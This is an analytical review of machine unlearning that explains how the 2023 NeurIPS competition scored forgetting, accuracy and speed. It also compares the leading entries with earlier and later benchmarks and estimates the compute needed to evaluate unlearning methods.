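# Trade-offs among forgetting quality, model utility and compute in machine unlearning

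## How the 2023 competition scored forgetting, accuracy and speed

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if some of its training data had never been used. Interest in it grew largely out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a photograph from a database doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. An outsider can sometimes tell that the photograph was used in training by running a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether a given example was in the training data. *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* (Pedregosa and Triantafillou, 2023) also mentions using unlearning to remove mislabelled, outdated or manipulated data.

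The forget set contains the training examples whose influence must be removed, and the retain set contains the rest. A developer can always train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. The forget set has no influence on this retrained model, so researchers usually treat it as the standard for perfect forgetting. However, retraining is slow and, for large models, very expensive. Leaving the original model unchanged takes no computation and keeps all of its accuracy, but forgets nothing. Adding random noise to the model's weights is quick and destroys traces of the forget set, but it also damages everything else the model has learned. An unlearning method starts from the original model and tries to get close to the retrained one with a fraction of the computation. It can fall short on forgetting, on the model's remaining accuracy (its utility) or on computing time.

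Before 2023, researchers had no agreed way to measure forgetting. Pedregosa and Triantafillou complained that nobody could compare methods directly, because some papers reported accuracy on the forget set, others the distance to a retrained model, and others the error rate of a membership inference attack. They and their colleagues therefore organised a competition at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, that scored every entry by the same rule. It ran from September to November 2023 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and 1,121 teams took part.

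### The task

In the competition's scenario, a model predicts people's age group from photographs of their faces, and some of the people in the training data then ask for their pictures to be deleted. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' own analysis, reports that the photographs came from CASIA-SURF, a dataset built for research on detecting fake faces, and that each was labelled with one of ten age groups. The model was a ResNet-18, a small, standard image-recognition network. After 30 passes through the training data, it correctly classified 98.98% of the training images and 96.43% of a separate test set.

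The forget set contained about 500 images, roughly 2% of the training data. The organisers kept all the pictures of each person in the same set, so that the retain set would not include other pictures of someone who had asked for deletion. The forget set covered only the first two of the ten age groups, and most of its images came from the most common age group, so the contest hardly tested the deletion of unusual examples.

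Contestants submitted code and received a score, but had no access to the photographs or to any of the models. The organisers kept the details of the attacks secret so that nobody could tailor a method to them. For the final ranking, the organisers used a new split into retain and forget sets.

Speed was a pass-or-fail test. Each entry had to run 512 times within eight hours, or about 56 seconds a run. *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), the organisers' description of the metric, puts the limit at about 20% of retraining time, which implies that fully retraining this small network takes under five minutes. Slides from a later talk, *Machine Unlearning*, by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, give 10%, but the 2023 document and the 2024 paper agree on 20%. The organisers reasoned that an approximate method will always forget somewhat less well than retraining,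 so only a large saving in time can justify using one.

### From a definition of forgetting to epsilon

The initial weights and the order of the training examples are random, so the same training procedure yields a slightly different model every time. The organisers therefore compared a distribution of unlearned models with a distribution of retrained ones. To measure how different the two distributions are, they borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data.

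Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set, $A$ the training algorithm and $U$ the unlearning algorithm. Then $U$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning, for this particular $D$, $S$ and $A$, if every set $R$ of possible models satisfies

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

and also satisfies the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. Pick any property that a model might have. Retrained models may show it at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as often as unlearned models do, and the other way round, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. If epsilon and delta are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the forgetting is exact. An epsilon of 0.69 allows one kind of model to show some property twice as often as the other. Earlier definitions demanded that the inequality hold for every dataset and every forget set. This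 one covers a single fixed pair, so a low epsilon is no promise about the next deletion request.

Nobody knows how to calculate epsilon exactly for methods like those in the contest, so the organisers estimated it from the performance of an attacker. The attacker receives a model and has to guess whether it is unlearned or retrained. Taking an unlearned model for a retrained one counts as a false positive, and the reverse mistake as a false negative. A theorem from differential privacy ties the rates of these errors (FPR and FNR) to epsilon. If the method really is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning, then every attacker, however clever, must obey

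$$\mathrm{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR} \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{FNR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With a small epsilon the two error rates cannot both be low. Solving each inequality for epsilon and keeping the larger answer turns an attacker's observed errors into an estimate:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{ \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}} \right\}.$$

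In the competition, the attacker had 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models. Comparing millions of weights would have been impractical, so the organisers reduced each model to one number per forget-set image. They took the probability $p$ that the model gave to the image's correct age group and converted it to $\log(p/(1-p))$, which brings the distribution of values closer to a bell curve. Each image therefore had two sets of 512 numbers, one from each kind of model.

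The attacks on those numbers were simple and used either one or two thresholds. With one threshold, the attacker assigns everything above it to whichever collection has the higher median. With two, the attacker assigns everything between them to the more sharply peaked collection. The two-threshold attacks matter because some unlearning methods produce a narrow spike in the middle of a broad spread of retrained values, which a single threshold can't separate well. The organisers tried many thresholds of both kinds, computed epsilon for each and kept the highest value, on the principle that good forgetting has to withstand the strongest attack.

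If an attack made no errors, it had separated the two collections perfectly, and epsilon became infinite. If exactly one error rate was zero, the organisers discarded the attack because they assumed that 512 samples were too few to have caught the rare error. This second rule favours the unlearning method when the discarded attack was actually strong.

The resulting epsilon is more useful for detecting bad forgetting than for certifying good forgetting. The inequalities apply to every possible attack, so one successful attack shows that the true epsilon is high, sampling error aside. If some threshold rules fail, a better attack may still exist, perhaps one that looks at the weights or at several images together. Researchers are still working on stronger comparisons, and *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) presents a newer test of whether two sets of observations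 come from different distributions.

### From epsilon to the final score

Each forget-set image now has its own epsilon, and the organisers converted it into points. They cut the range from 0 to 6.5 into 13 bins of width 0.5. An image in the first bin earns one point, and the award halves with each further bin:

$$H = \frac{2}{2^{n}}, \qquad n = 1, 2, \dots, 13.$$

The range stops at 6.5 because the smallest error rate above zero with 512 samples is 1/512, which limits finite values of epsilon to at most 6.24. Forgetting quality, $F$, is the average number of points over the forget set.

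The published scoring formulas differ by a factor of two. Triantafillou and colleagues print the bin index as epsilon divided by 0.5 and rounded down, which gives the first bin index 0 and therefore two points, although they also state that the index starts at 1. The 2023 document lists the awards as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and this section uses those values. The printed formula would double every $F$ and leave all rankings unchanged, but anyone comparing scores across papers needs to know which version each paper used.

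Utility comes in through two ratios. The organisers averaged the accuracy of the unlearned models on the retain set and divided it by that of the retrained models, then did the same on the test set. For entries within the time limit,

$$\text{final score} = F \times \frac{\text{retain accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{retain accuracy, retrained}} \times \frac{\text{test accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{test accuracy, retrained}}.$$

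A small invented case shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that the best attack on some image has a false positive rate of 0.30 and a false negative rate of 0.40, with delta close to zero. The two candidates for epsilon are log(0.70/0.40) = 0.56 and log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. The larger one counts and falls in the second bin, so the image earns half a point. Let the forget set consist of this image and three others:

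| Image | Epsilon | Bin | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 7 | 0.016 |

The average is $F$ = 0.44. If the unlearned models keep 98% of the retrained models' accuracy on the retain set and 95% on the test set, the final score is 0.44 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.41. A submission with better forgetting, $F$ = 0.50, that keeps only 90% of the accuracy on the retain set and 88% on the test set scores slightly lower, at 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.40.

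Real entries scored far lower than this. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, by Ahn, Lee and colleagues, whose team finished eighth, reports a score of about 0.102 for the team's best run. The organisers' baseline, which only trains the original model a little longer on the retain set, scored about 0.046. If the model had kept its full accuracy and every image had scored the same, a score of 0.1 would correspond to an epsilon of around 2. At that level, an attacker whose two error rates are equal guesses correctly 88% of the time.

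### The value judgements in the formula

Because the score multiplies its three factors, a 1% relative loss in $F$ lowers it as much as a 1% relative loss in either retain or test accuracy, and a method that loses 1% on both accuracies is penalised twice. The factors vary over different ranges, however. Usable models differ in accuracy by a few per cent, whereas moving every image up by one bin doubles $F$. A contestant who managed that could let both accuracies fall by 29% and keep the same score. With $F$ near 0.1, as in real entries, one percentage point of test accuracy offsets roughly 0.001 of $F$. A hospital or bank that needed its model to keep working would probably weight forgetting and accuracy differently.

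The accuracy ratios also have no upper limit. The organisers described good utility as accuracy close to that of the retrained models, but an unlearned model that is more accurate than the retrained ones gets a ratio above 1, so it is rewarded for departing from that standard. The bonus was small in this contest. If the retrained models matched the original model's 96.43% accuracy on the test set, even a perfect test result would have added less than 4%.

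Averaging has larger consequences. The fourth image in the example has an epsilon of 3.1, at which an attacker with equal error rates is right about 96% of the time, so the method has in effect failed to protect the person in that picture. Yet if the attacker were always right about that image, $F$ would drop by only 0.004. Lowering the second image's epsilon from 0.69 to 0.49 would raise $F$ by 0.125. Contestants therefore had most to gain from images that were already nearly forgotten. Because the points fall so steeply as epsilon first rises from zero, the score can also favour uneven treatment. The four epsilons in the table average 1.3, and a method that gave all four images an epsilon of 1.3 would get an $F$ of 0.25 instead of 0.44.

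The organisers considered scoring each method by its worst image, but worried that this would be too pessimistic and would fail to tell methods apart, since many might look alike in the worst case but differ considerably over the rest of the forget set. They thought quantiles were too coarse, and they binned the epsilons to reduce the effect of noise in the raw values. Their later analysis gives some support to the worry about worst-case scoring. A few images had an epsilon near the measurable maximum under all twelve methods that Triantafillou and colleagues examined, so a worst-case score would have rated all twelve similarly poorly.

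In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024) argue that without a strict guarantee, people who ask for deletion will care mainly about the worst that could happen to them, which an average does not show. They reuse the competition's epsilon for each image but keep the whole distribution of values. The organisers' use of an average is defensible for ranking a thousand entries, because a contest needs a number that separates the entrants. But the distribution is a better basis for deciding whether a method is fit to answer a legal request, and the images that no method could forget are a reason to look at it before trusting any value of $F$.

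The formula also rewards variety among the 512 runs. Ahn and colleagues scored 0.0496 with plain fine-tuning, 0.0486 when they used Fisher information, a statistical measure, to choose important parts of the network to reset, and 0.0617 when they reset layers at random. They explain that the informed choice hit the same places in every run, so the resulting models were too alike to resemble a spread of retrained ones. According to slides by Triantafillou and colleagues, another team produced 246 of its 512 models with one method and 266 with a quite different one. The definition partly justifies rewarding variety, since an attacker could recognise a method that always leaves the same traces. But a person who asks for deletion gets only one model, and when a team mixes two methods, chance determines which method produced it.

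The competition demanded variety from unlearning methods partly because it started all 512 runs from the same original model, although under the definition chance enters both in training that model and in unlearning it. *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning Using Only a Single Training Seed* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) examined how using a single original model affects simpler measures, namely accuracy on the retain and forget sets. It compared eleven runs from one trained ResNet-18 with runs from eleven separately trained ones. Two deterministic methods, which give identical results whenever they start from the same model, varied widely between starting models, and repeating only the unlearning step could not reveal that variation. The comparison was small, with one instance of each design per dataset, but it suggests that a method with little randomness of its own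 could have scored well or badly in the competition depending on which original model the organisers used.

The competition gave a method that finished in one second no more credit for speed than one that took 55 seconds. Contestants therefore had good reason to use all the time allowed, and the winning team enlarged its training batches to fit eight passes within the limit instead of six.

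## Whether the competition's methods beat earlier ones

Most of the leading entries worked in two phases. The erase phase degraded what the model had learned from the forget set, and the repair phase restored its accuracy, usually by training on the retain set. Triantafillou and colleagues, who proposed this description after the contest, warn that the phases overlap. Repair also erases a little, because a network trained on only part of its old data gradually loses what it learned from the rest, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set relies on this effect alone to unlearn.

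### How the leading entries work

Fanchuan, the winning entry, first makes one pass over the forget set, pushing the model's outputs towards a uniform distribution, which gives all ten age groups the same probability. This goes too far, because models retrained without those images still classify 85.6% of them correctly, so later repair has to undo part of the damage. Fanchuan then runs eight rounds, each with a forgetting phase and a repair phase. The forgetting phase adjusts the model with a contrastive loss, which depends on how similar its outputs on forget-set images are to its outputs on randomly drawn retain-set images. The repair phase is one ordinary training pass over the retain set.

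Kookmin, in second place, resets some of the weights in the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. To choose them, it computes each weight's gradient for a loss that falls when the model does well on the retain set and badly on the forget set. It gives new random values to the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest gradients, where a slight change would hardly affect the loss. It then fine-tunes on the retain set and trains the other convolutional weights at a tenth of the normal learning rate.

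Sebastian, in fourth place, is much blunter. It resets 99% of the weights in the convolutional and fully connected layers, all except those with the largest absolute values, and then trains the model on the retain set. An extra loss term keeps the model's prediction confidence close to the original's.

The organisers analysed four more entries. Seif, in third place, adds random noise to the convolutional weights, and Amnesiacs resets the first convolutional layer and the final layer. Sun resets the final layer and repeatedly adds noise to randomly chosen layers, while Forget repeatedly resets randomly chosen layers. Of the seven entries, only Fanchuan and Kookmin use the forget-set images. The other five damage the network in general and then train it again on the permitted data, so they are closer to a shortened retraining than to a targeted deletion.

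The phases of different entries don't always combine well. Seif's repair phase takes larger steps on batches with many images from the most common age group. When the organisers swapped it into Kookmin and Fanchuan, Kookmin improved slightly but Fanchuan got worse. They suspect Fanchuan's constant alternation makes it less stable. They didn't retune anything after the swap, so better combinations may exist.

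### The organisers' comparison

Triantafillou and colleagues compared the seven entries with plain fine-tuning and five published methods. NegGrad+ trains the model to lower its error on the retain set and simultaneously raise it on the forget set. SCRUB trains a new model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set and depart from them on the forget set. Random Label trains the model on forget-set images with random labels, and the organisers added a repair phase. SalUn restricts Random Label to the weights that matter most for the forget set. L1 Sparse fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty that drives weights towards zero.

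This comparison was more thorough than the contest itself. Each estimate of forgetting quality, $F$, used 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models, and the organisers made ten estimates per method. Several entries beat the published methods on both $F$ and the final score. Sebastian had the highest $F$, but its score was also reduced the most for lost accuracy, which isn't surprising for a method that discards nearly all the weights. SCRUB kept high accuracy on both the retain set and the test set but had a low $F$, and plain fine-tuning had the lowest $F$. Kookmin and Seif did well on the retain set and less well on the test set.

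Sebastian and Forget had the two best average scores ($F$), but the images that were hardest to forget were mostly different for each method. Forget left very few images with an epsilon above 4, fewer than other top methods did. Someone mainly concerned about the worst-protected people might therefore prefer Forget.

### Did the older methods have a fair chance?

Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that the field has made substantial progress. To support that conclusion, the competition's methods must outscore earlier ones in a fair comparison, and their advantage must hold on other data and under other measures of forgetting.

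The organisers say that the entries had a strong advantage. Contestants could watch their score on a public leaderboard as they worked, whereas the older methods come from papers with different aims and measures. The seven entries were also selected from a very large field, so some may have ranked highly by luck, although the new data split for the final ranking removed some of that luck. To compensate, the organisers tuned the five published methods directly on the final score, which would take too much compute in ordinary use. They tried 27 combinations of settings for each method, or 15 for L1 Sparse, and scored every combination ten times.

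Tuning the earlier methods removes only part of the entries' advantage. For NegGrad+, the best value of the parameter that balances its two losses was the largest of the three tried, so a wider search might have found a better one. Tuning also changes only a method's settings, while contestants could rewrite their whole algorithm after a disappointing score. The entries also did better than fine-tuning under a simpler membership inference attack, which is somewhat reassuring, but their ranking changed and the margins of error were too wide for firm conclusions.

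The organisers also tested the methods on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, with a known writer for every image. They matched it to the face data as closely as they could, using 30,400 images and a forget set of 467 that shared no writers with the retain set. They ran the methods once with the settings from the face data and once after light tuning. Only some of the entries still beat the published methods. Sebastian was by far the best without new tuning, and Random Label overtook some of the entries after light tuning. The organisers found no good settings for Fanchuan, though they varied only its three learning rates.

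The organisers stress that this experiment tests how easily a method transfers, and that a poor result after little tuning doesn't show that the method can't work. I think such a result still counts against the broad claim of progress, because a developer with a new dataset and a deletion request would be using the method after similarly little tuning.

### An independent test

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) ran a broader comparison and tuned every method far more. It tested 18 methods, including seven competition entries, on five image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace. It used ResNet-18 on all five and TinyViT, a small vision transformer, on all but UTKFace, for a total of nine combinations. For each combination, every method got 300 trials to find its best settings and then ran from ten original models with different random seeds. The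 forget set was a random 10% of the training data.

Their first measure is how far the unlearned model's accuracy strays from the retrained model's. With $a_u$ and $a_r$ for the accuracies of the unlearned and retrained models,

$$\text{deviation} = \sum_{\text{retain, forget, test}} \left|\frac{a_u}{a_r} - 1\right|.$$

Unlike the competition's score, this measure penalises a model for being more accurate than the retrained one. The second measure is how well the model resists a membership inference attack that uses the model's losses to try to tell forget-set images from unseen ones. For each measure and combination, Cadet and colleagues sorted the methods into a best, a middle and a worst group, and ranked them by how often they reached the best group. They also counted how often each method lay on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method was better on one measure and at least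 as good on the other.

They renamed the entries, and the table matches the new names to the teams. The two "best group" columns and the frontier column show counts out of nine, and the speed-ups over retraining are averages for ResNet-18.

| Method | Name in *Deep Unlearn* | Best group, accuracy | Best group, attack | On the frontier | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan (1st) | FCS | 6 | 5 | 1 | 7.0 |
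| Kookmin (2nd) | MSG | 8 | 9 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Seif (3rd) | CFW | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Sebastian (4th) | PRMQ | 7 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Fifth-placed entry | CT | 7 | 9 | 3 | 10.6 |
| Amnesiacs (6th) | KDE | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Sun (7th) | RNI | 2 | 7 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuning | FT | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5.7 |
| SalUn | SalUN | 6 | 6 | 0 | 18.7 |
| NegGrad+ | NG+ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 7.6 |

Kookmin and CT did best overall, and Fanchuan ranked in the middle. CT is a simple method that transposes the weights in the convolutional layers and then trains on the retain set. The organisers left it out of their analysis because they couldn't reproduce it.

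These results are better evidence for the entries than the organisers' own comparison, because the entries were not designed for these measures. Five entries reached the best group for accuracy more often than any of the eight recently published methods in the study. The entries were also more dependable, as they always produced a usable model from all ten starting points, while five of the eight published methods failed to do so at least once.

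Fine-tuning tied with Kookmin for first place on accuracy, so a simple baseline with well-chosen settings could evidently beat the published methods without much difficulty. The best entries improved most clearly in resistance to the attack, where Kookmin and CT were in the best group all nine times and fine-tuning was six times.

The competition's time limit corresponds to a speed-up of about five over retraining, and Kookmin fell short of that on three of the five datasets. Fanchuan's average speed-up depends on CIFAR-10, where it ran 22.5 times faster than retraining, compared with 2.1 to 4.3 times on the other datasets. Settings were chosen without regard to running time, so faster versions of some methods may be possible.

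### Why the verdicts differ

Kookmin led both rankings but never reached the frontier. The rankings reward a method for staying close to the best everywhere, even if it narrowly loses each time. On ResNet-18, Amnesiacs narrowly beat it on FashionMNIST, SCRUB on CIFAR-10, CT on UTKFace and Sebastian on CIFAR-100. Some of these margins are tiny. On MNIST, nearly every method came within 0.01 of the retrained model's accuracy, so being on the frontier there means little.

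CIFAR-100 on ResNet-18 separates the methods much more clearly:

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Deviation | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Kookmin | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Fanchuan | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| CT | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
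| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Kookmin's test accuracy was 0.38, against 0.55 for retraining, and its deviation was almost as large as that of the original model before unlearning. Kookmin's model still resisted the attack perfectly, because the attack relies on a difference between forget-set images and unseen images, and the model was equally poor on both. Fanchuan, which ranked in the middle overall, had the smallest deviation of any method here, but the attack did slightly better than chance against it.

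The hyperparameter search may have contributed to Kookmin's result, because it gave one percentage point of attack accuracy as much weight as a gap of two points on each of the retain, forget and validation sets. Kookmin was still in the middle group for accuracy, because gradient ascent, which only raises the error on the forget set, did badly enough to form the worst group by itself.

The two studies also measure forgetting differently. The competition's $F$ compares many models on a single image, while the main attack in *Deep Unlearn* compares a single model's losses across two sets of images. A method can pass the second test by matching the overall pattern of losses, even if its outputs on particular images would fail the first. Triantafillou and colleagues also found that methods with similar accuracy gaps on the forget set could have very different values of $F$, so accuracy is no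 substitute for it. These differences in measurement help to explain how fine-tuning could come last in one study and near the top in the other. Tuning also matters, since the competition's baseline made a single pass over the retain set, while Cadet and colleagues searched for the best number of passes.

The forget sets also differ. A random 10% of the data resembles the test set, and the retrained model in the table is equally accurate on both. An unlearning method can therefore succeed by making the model treat forget-set images like any other unseen images. In the competition, retrained models did about eleven percentage points worse on the forget set than the original model did on the test set, so test images were a poor guide to how the unlearned model should behave on the forget set.

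Cadet and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, U-LiRA, against the leading methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Like the competition's attacks, it tests each image separately using many models, in this case 640. Kookmin and CT both did well against it. Kookmin therefore does well under both approaches to measuring forgetting, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 is a reason to check its utility on each new dataset before using it there.

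### Later benchmarks

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 methods, four of them competition entries, including Fanchuan, Kookmin and CT. Depending on the test, the model had to forget random images, a whole class, images that were especially easy or hard for the original model, or images that an attacker had poisoned. The competition's winners did well in some of these scenarios and poorly in others, as did methods from leading conferences. But the study used the settings from each method's original publication. Given Fanchuan's trouble on FEMNIST, some of the inconsistency may come from settings that didn't suit the new task.

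Other researchers now use the competition's entries as baselines. Huang and Wang (2026) compare *GRIN+*, their method for removing patients' data from medical image classifiers, with Kookmin, CT and Amnesiacs, which they treat as the state of the art. *Deep Unlearn* placed the same three methods in its top three on both measures. Like Kookmin, GRIN+ uses gradients to select weights, but it picks those with large gradients on the forget set and small ones on the retain set.

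There is less evidence on vision transformers. On TinyViT, Kookmin shared first place on both of *Deep Unlearn*'s measures, and CT shared first place against the attack. Both methods alter convolutional layers, which TinyViT has, so they may need changes for transformers with fewer of these layers. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, tested larger transformers but none of the competition's entries. They found that rankings from convolutional networks don't carry over to transformers. NegGrad+, a method the organisers used for comparison in 2024, was consistently strong, so it is unclear whether the entries would still beat it on these larger transformers.

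The competition's entries also have not been tested on large datasets, since the studies that ran them used at most about 70,000 images. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) used ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million images, and removed 100 of its 1,000 classes. Random Label and SalUn, which had done well on CIFAR-10, did much worse at this scale. The ranking of the methods also changed when Kim and colleagues compared the models' internal representations instead of their outputs. They didn't test any of the competition's entries, most of which reset or disturb large parts of the network and might perform quite differently when internal representations are compared.

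## What unlearning costs, and what it costs to check

Using an unlearning method takes three kinds of work. Someone first has to find settings that suit the model and the data. Each deletion then requires a run of the method, which the competition capped at about 20% of retraining time. Because approximate methods for neural networks come with no guarantee, someone also has to check that the method really forgets. Published speed-ups usually cover only the single run, which is often by far the least work of the three.

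The organisers' own comparison gives a rough idea of how much computation tuning takes. For four of the five published methods, Triantafillou and colleagues scored 27 combinations of settings ten times each. Each score required 512 unlearned models, which makes 138,240 unlearning runs per method. If every run had used the full time allowed, tuning one method would have taken as much computation as 27,648 retrainings. Most runs were probably much shorter, because these methods make only a few passes over the data, while training from scratch took 30. The contestants made 1,923 submissions, each of which needed 512 runs to score, so the contest used up to about 985,000 unlearning runs.

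### How many models an evaluation needs

Checking takes a lot of compute because measuring forgetting quality, $F$, means comparing two distributions of models, and every sample from either distribution is a trained network. Each estimate of $F$ uses $N$ unlearned models and $N$ retrained models, and the evaluator repeats the estimate $E$ times to get a margin of error.

The organisers' "full" setup trains new original and retrained models for every repeat. Bootstrapping trains a smaller pool, here $8N$ models of each kind, and draws from it at random, so the same model can appear more than once. The evaluator can also train $N$ models of each kind once and repeat only the unlearning. The setup that needs the least compute starts every unlearning run from the same original model. The competition used this setup, with $N = 512$ and a single estimate.

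| Setup | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearning runs | Total cost, in retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, $N$ = 1,024, $E$ = 20 | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 | 45,056 |
| Bootstrapping, $N$ = 1,024, $E$ = 20 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 18,022 |
| Reused models, $N$ = 1,024, $E$ = 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20,480 | 6,144 |
| Competition, $N$ = 512, $E$ = 1 | 1 | 512 | 512 | 614 |

The last column assumes that an unlearning run takes 20% of retraining time and that training an original model takes as long as retraining. It leaves out the competition's single original model, which a developer would already have. Reusing the trained models cuts the number of trainings by 95% but total compute by only 86%, because each of the 20 repeats still runs the unlearning method 1,024 times.

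The ranking of the methods was stable across the first three setups, but the setup that started from a single original model gave Fanchuan too low an $F$. Fanchuan adds no random noise, and the organisers suspect that models unlearned from one starting point can't cover the full range of retrained models. Fanchuan still won the competition, which used this setup.

Triantafillou and colleagues normally choose the best threshold for an attack and measure its errors on the same models, which makes the attacker look slightly too strong. To check for this overfitting, they also measured the errors on a fresh set of models. This raised $F$ somewhat but did not change the ranking. Varying the number of models used for the measurement did not change the ranking either.

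These results suggest that a fairly small evaluation is enough to rank methods. But a developer who must answer a deletion request also needs to know how large epsilon is, and a small evaluation limits the values that can be measured. With $N$ models of each kind, the largest finite epsilon that can be measured is $\log(N-1)$, which is 6.2 for 512 models but only 2.9 for 20.

### When an evaluation pays for itself

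Suppose that an unlearning run takes a fraction $r$ of retraining time. A competition-style evaluation costs $N$ retrainings and $N$ unlearning runs, or $N(1+r)$ retrainings in total. Each later deletion saves $1-r$ of a retraining, so the number of deletions needed to recover the cost is

$$\frac{N(1+r)}{1-r}.$$

With $N$ = 512 and $r$ = 0.2, the evaluation takes as much compute as about 614 retrainings, which unlearning recovers after 768 deletions. Faster unlearning helps only a little, since even an instantaneous method would need 512 deletions. The 614 retrainings take about 48 hours for the competition's small network, but if a model takes a week to retrain, they would take almost twelve years on the same hardware.

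A "deletion" here is one run of the method, which can cover many people. A developer who processes requests in weekly batches would need almost 15 years to reach 768 runs, and would surely have replaced the model by then.

Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that approximate unlearning has no point if every use of a method requires an evaluation that takes more compute than retraining. They suggest that one evaluation could cover many deletions, provided there are strong indications that the method's performance doesn't change unexpectedly on new forget sets or datasets.

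The evidence for that condition is mixed, and is most encouraging for new forget sets of the same kind. The final ranking and the later analysis each used a new random split of the face data, and several leading entries still beat the older methods. But the organisers drew all these forget sets in the same way, mostly from the most common age group, and real requests may come from more unusual people. Changing the dataset is riskier. On handwritten characters, only some of the entries beat the older methods, and the organisers found no good settings for Fanchuan, so a developer would be unwise to rely on an evaluation from other data.

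A developer's second deletion would normally start from the model produced by the first, so small errors could build up over hundreds of runs. The competition's results do not show whether this happens, because every run started from a model that had never been through unlearning. The developer could instead return to the original model each time and delete everything requested so far, but then the forget set would keep growing.

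Spreading the compute over many requests therefore makes most sense for a service that receives a steady stream of similar requests about one model that takes a lot of compute to retrain. For simple models on small datasets, *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) notes that retraining is feasible and often preferable. The competition's own network fits that description, since it takes under five minutes to retrain.

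### Dividing a budget between training and unlearning

An evaluator with a fixed budget can train more starting models or run the unlearning method more often on each. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, worked out how to divide the money. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so a new training seed gives a new starting model and a new unlearning seed gives a new run from the same model. If the evaluator trains $I$ models and runs the method $J$ times on each, the variance of the average result is

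$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to the starting models, and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the variance between runs from the same model. Extra unlearning runs reduce only the second term.

Let $\rho$ be the share of the total variance that comes from training, and let $c_{\text{train}}$ and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ be the costs of one training and one unlearning run, including its evaluation. If both sources contribute to the variance, the recommended number of runs per model is

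$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}},$$

rounded up. The evaluator then trains as many models as the budget allows.

Suppose the compute budget equals 160 trainings, an unlearning run uses 20% as much compute as a training, and 40% of the variance comes from training. The formula gives 2.7 unlearning runs per model, which the evaluator rounds to three. Each model then requires the compute of 1.6 trainings, including its unlearning runs, so the budget covers 100 models. Using the same budget on one starting model would allow 795 unlearning runs, but the margin of error would be about eight times as wide.

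To measure how much of the variance comes from training and how much from unlearning, Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 ResNet-18 models for each image-classification scenario and ran each stochastic method ten times per model. SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, gives the same result every time on a given model once a fault in its published code is corrected, so all its variation comes from training. When the task was to forget a whole class, training accounted on average for 52% of the variance in forget-set accuracy for UNSIR, which first damages the model with specially constructed noise and then repairs it. The figure was 41% for Bad Teacher, which makes the model imitate an untrained network on the forget set. For retain-set accuracy, training accounted for 30% of the variance for UNSIR and 24% for Random Label, so repeated unlearning runs mattered more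 than repeated training runs for these two methods.

The number of models needed varies just as much. To estimate forget-set accuracy to within a 95% confidence interval one percentage point wide, an evaluator would need an average of 736 starting models for UNSIR, 45 for Bad Teacher and one for Random Label. For UNSIR and Bad Teacher, the number differs widely depending on the class to be forgotten. These averages are for accuracy, so they don't show how many models a reliable estimate of $F$ requires. There is still a strong reason to use several starting models, and producing them doesn't always take long. Lanyon and colleagues found the same problem in a language model with about a billion parameters, where fine-tuning a new starting model took roughly ten minutes.

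### Unlearning fewer examples

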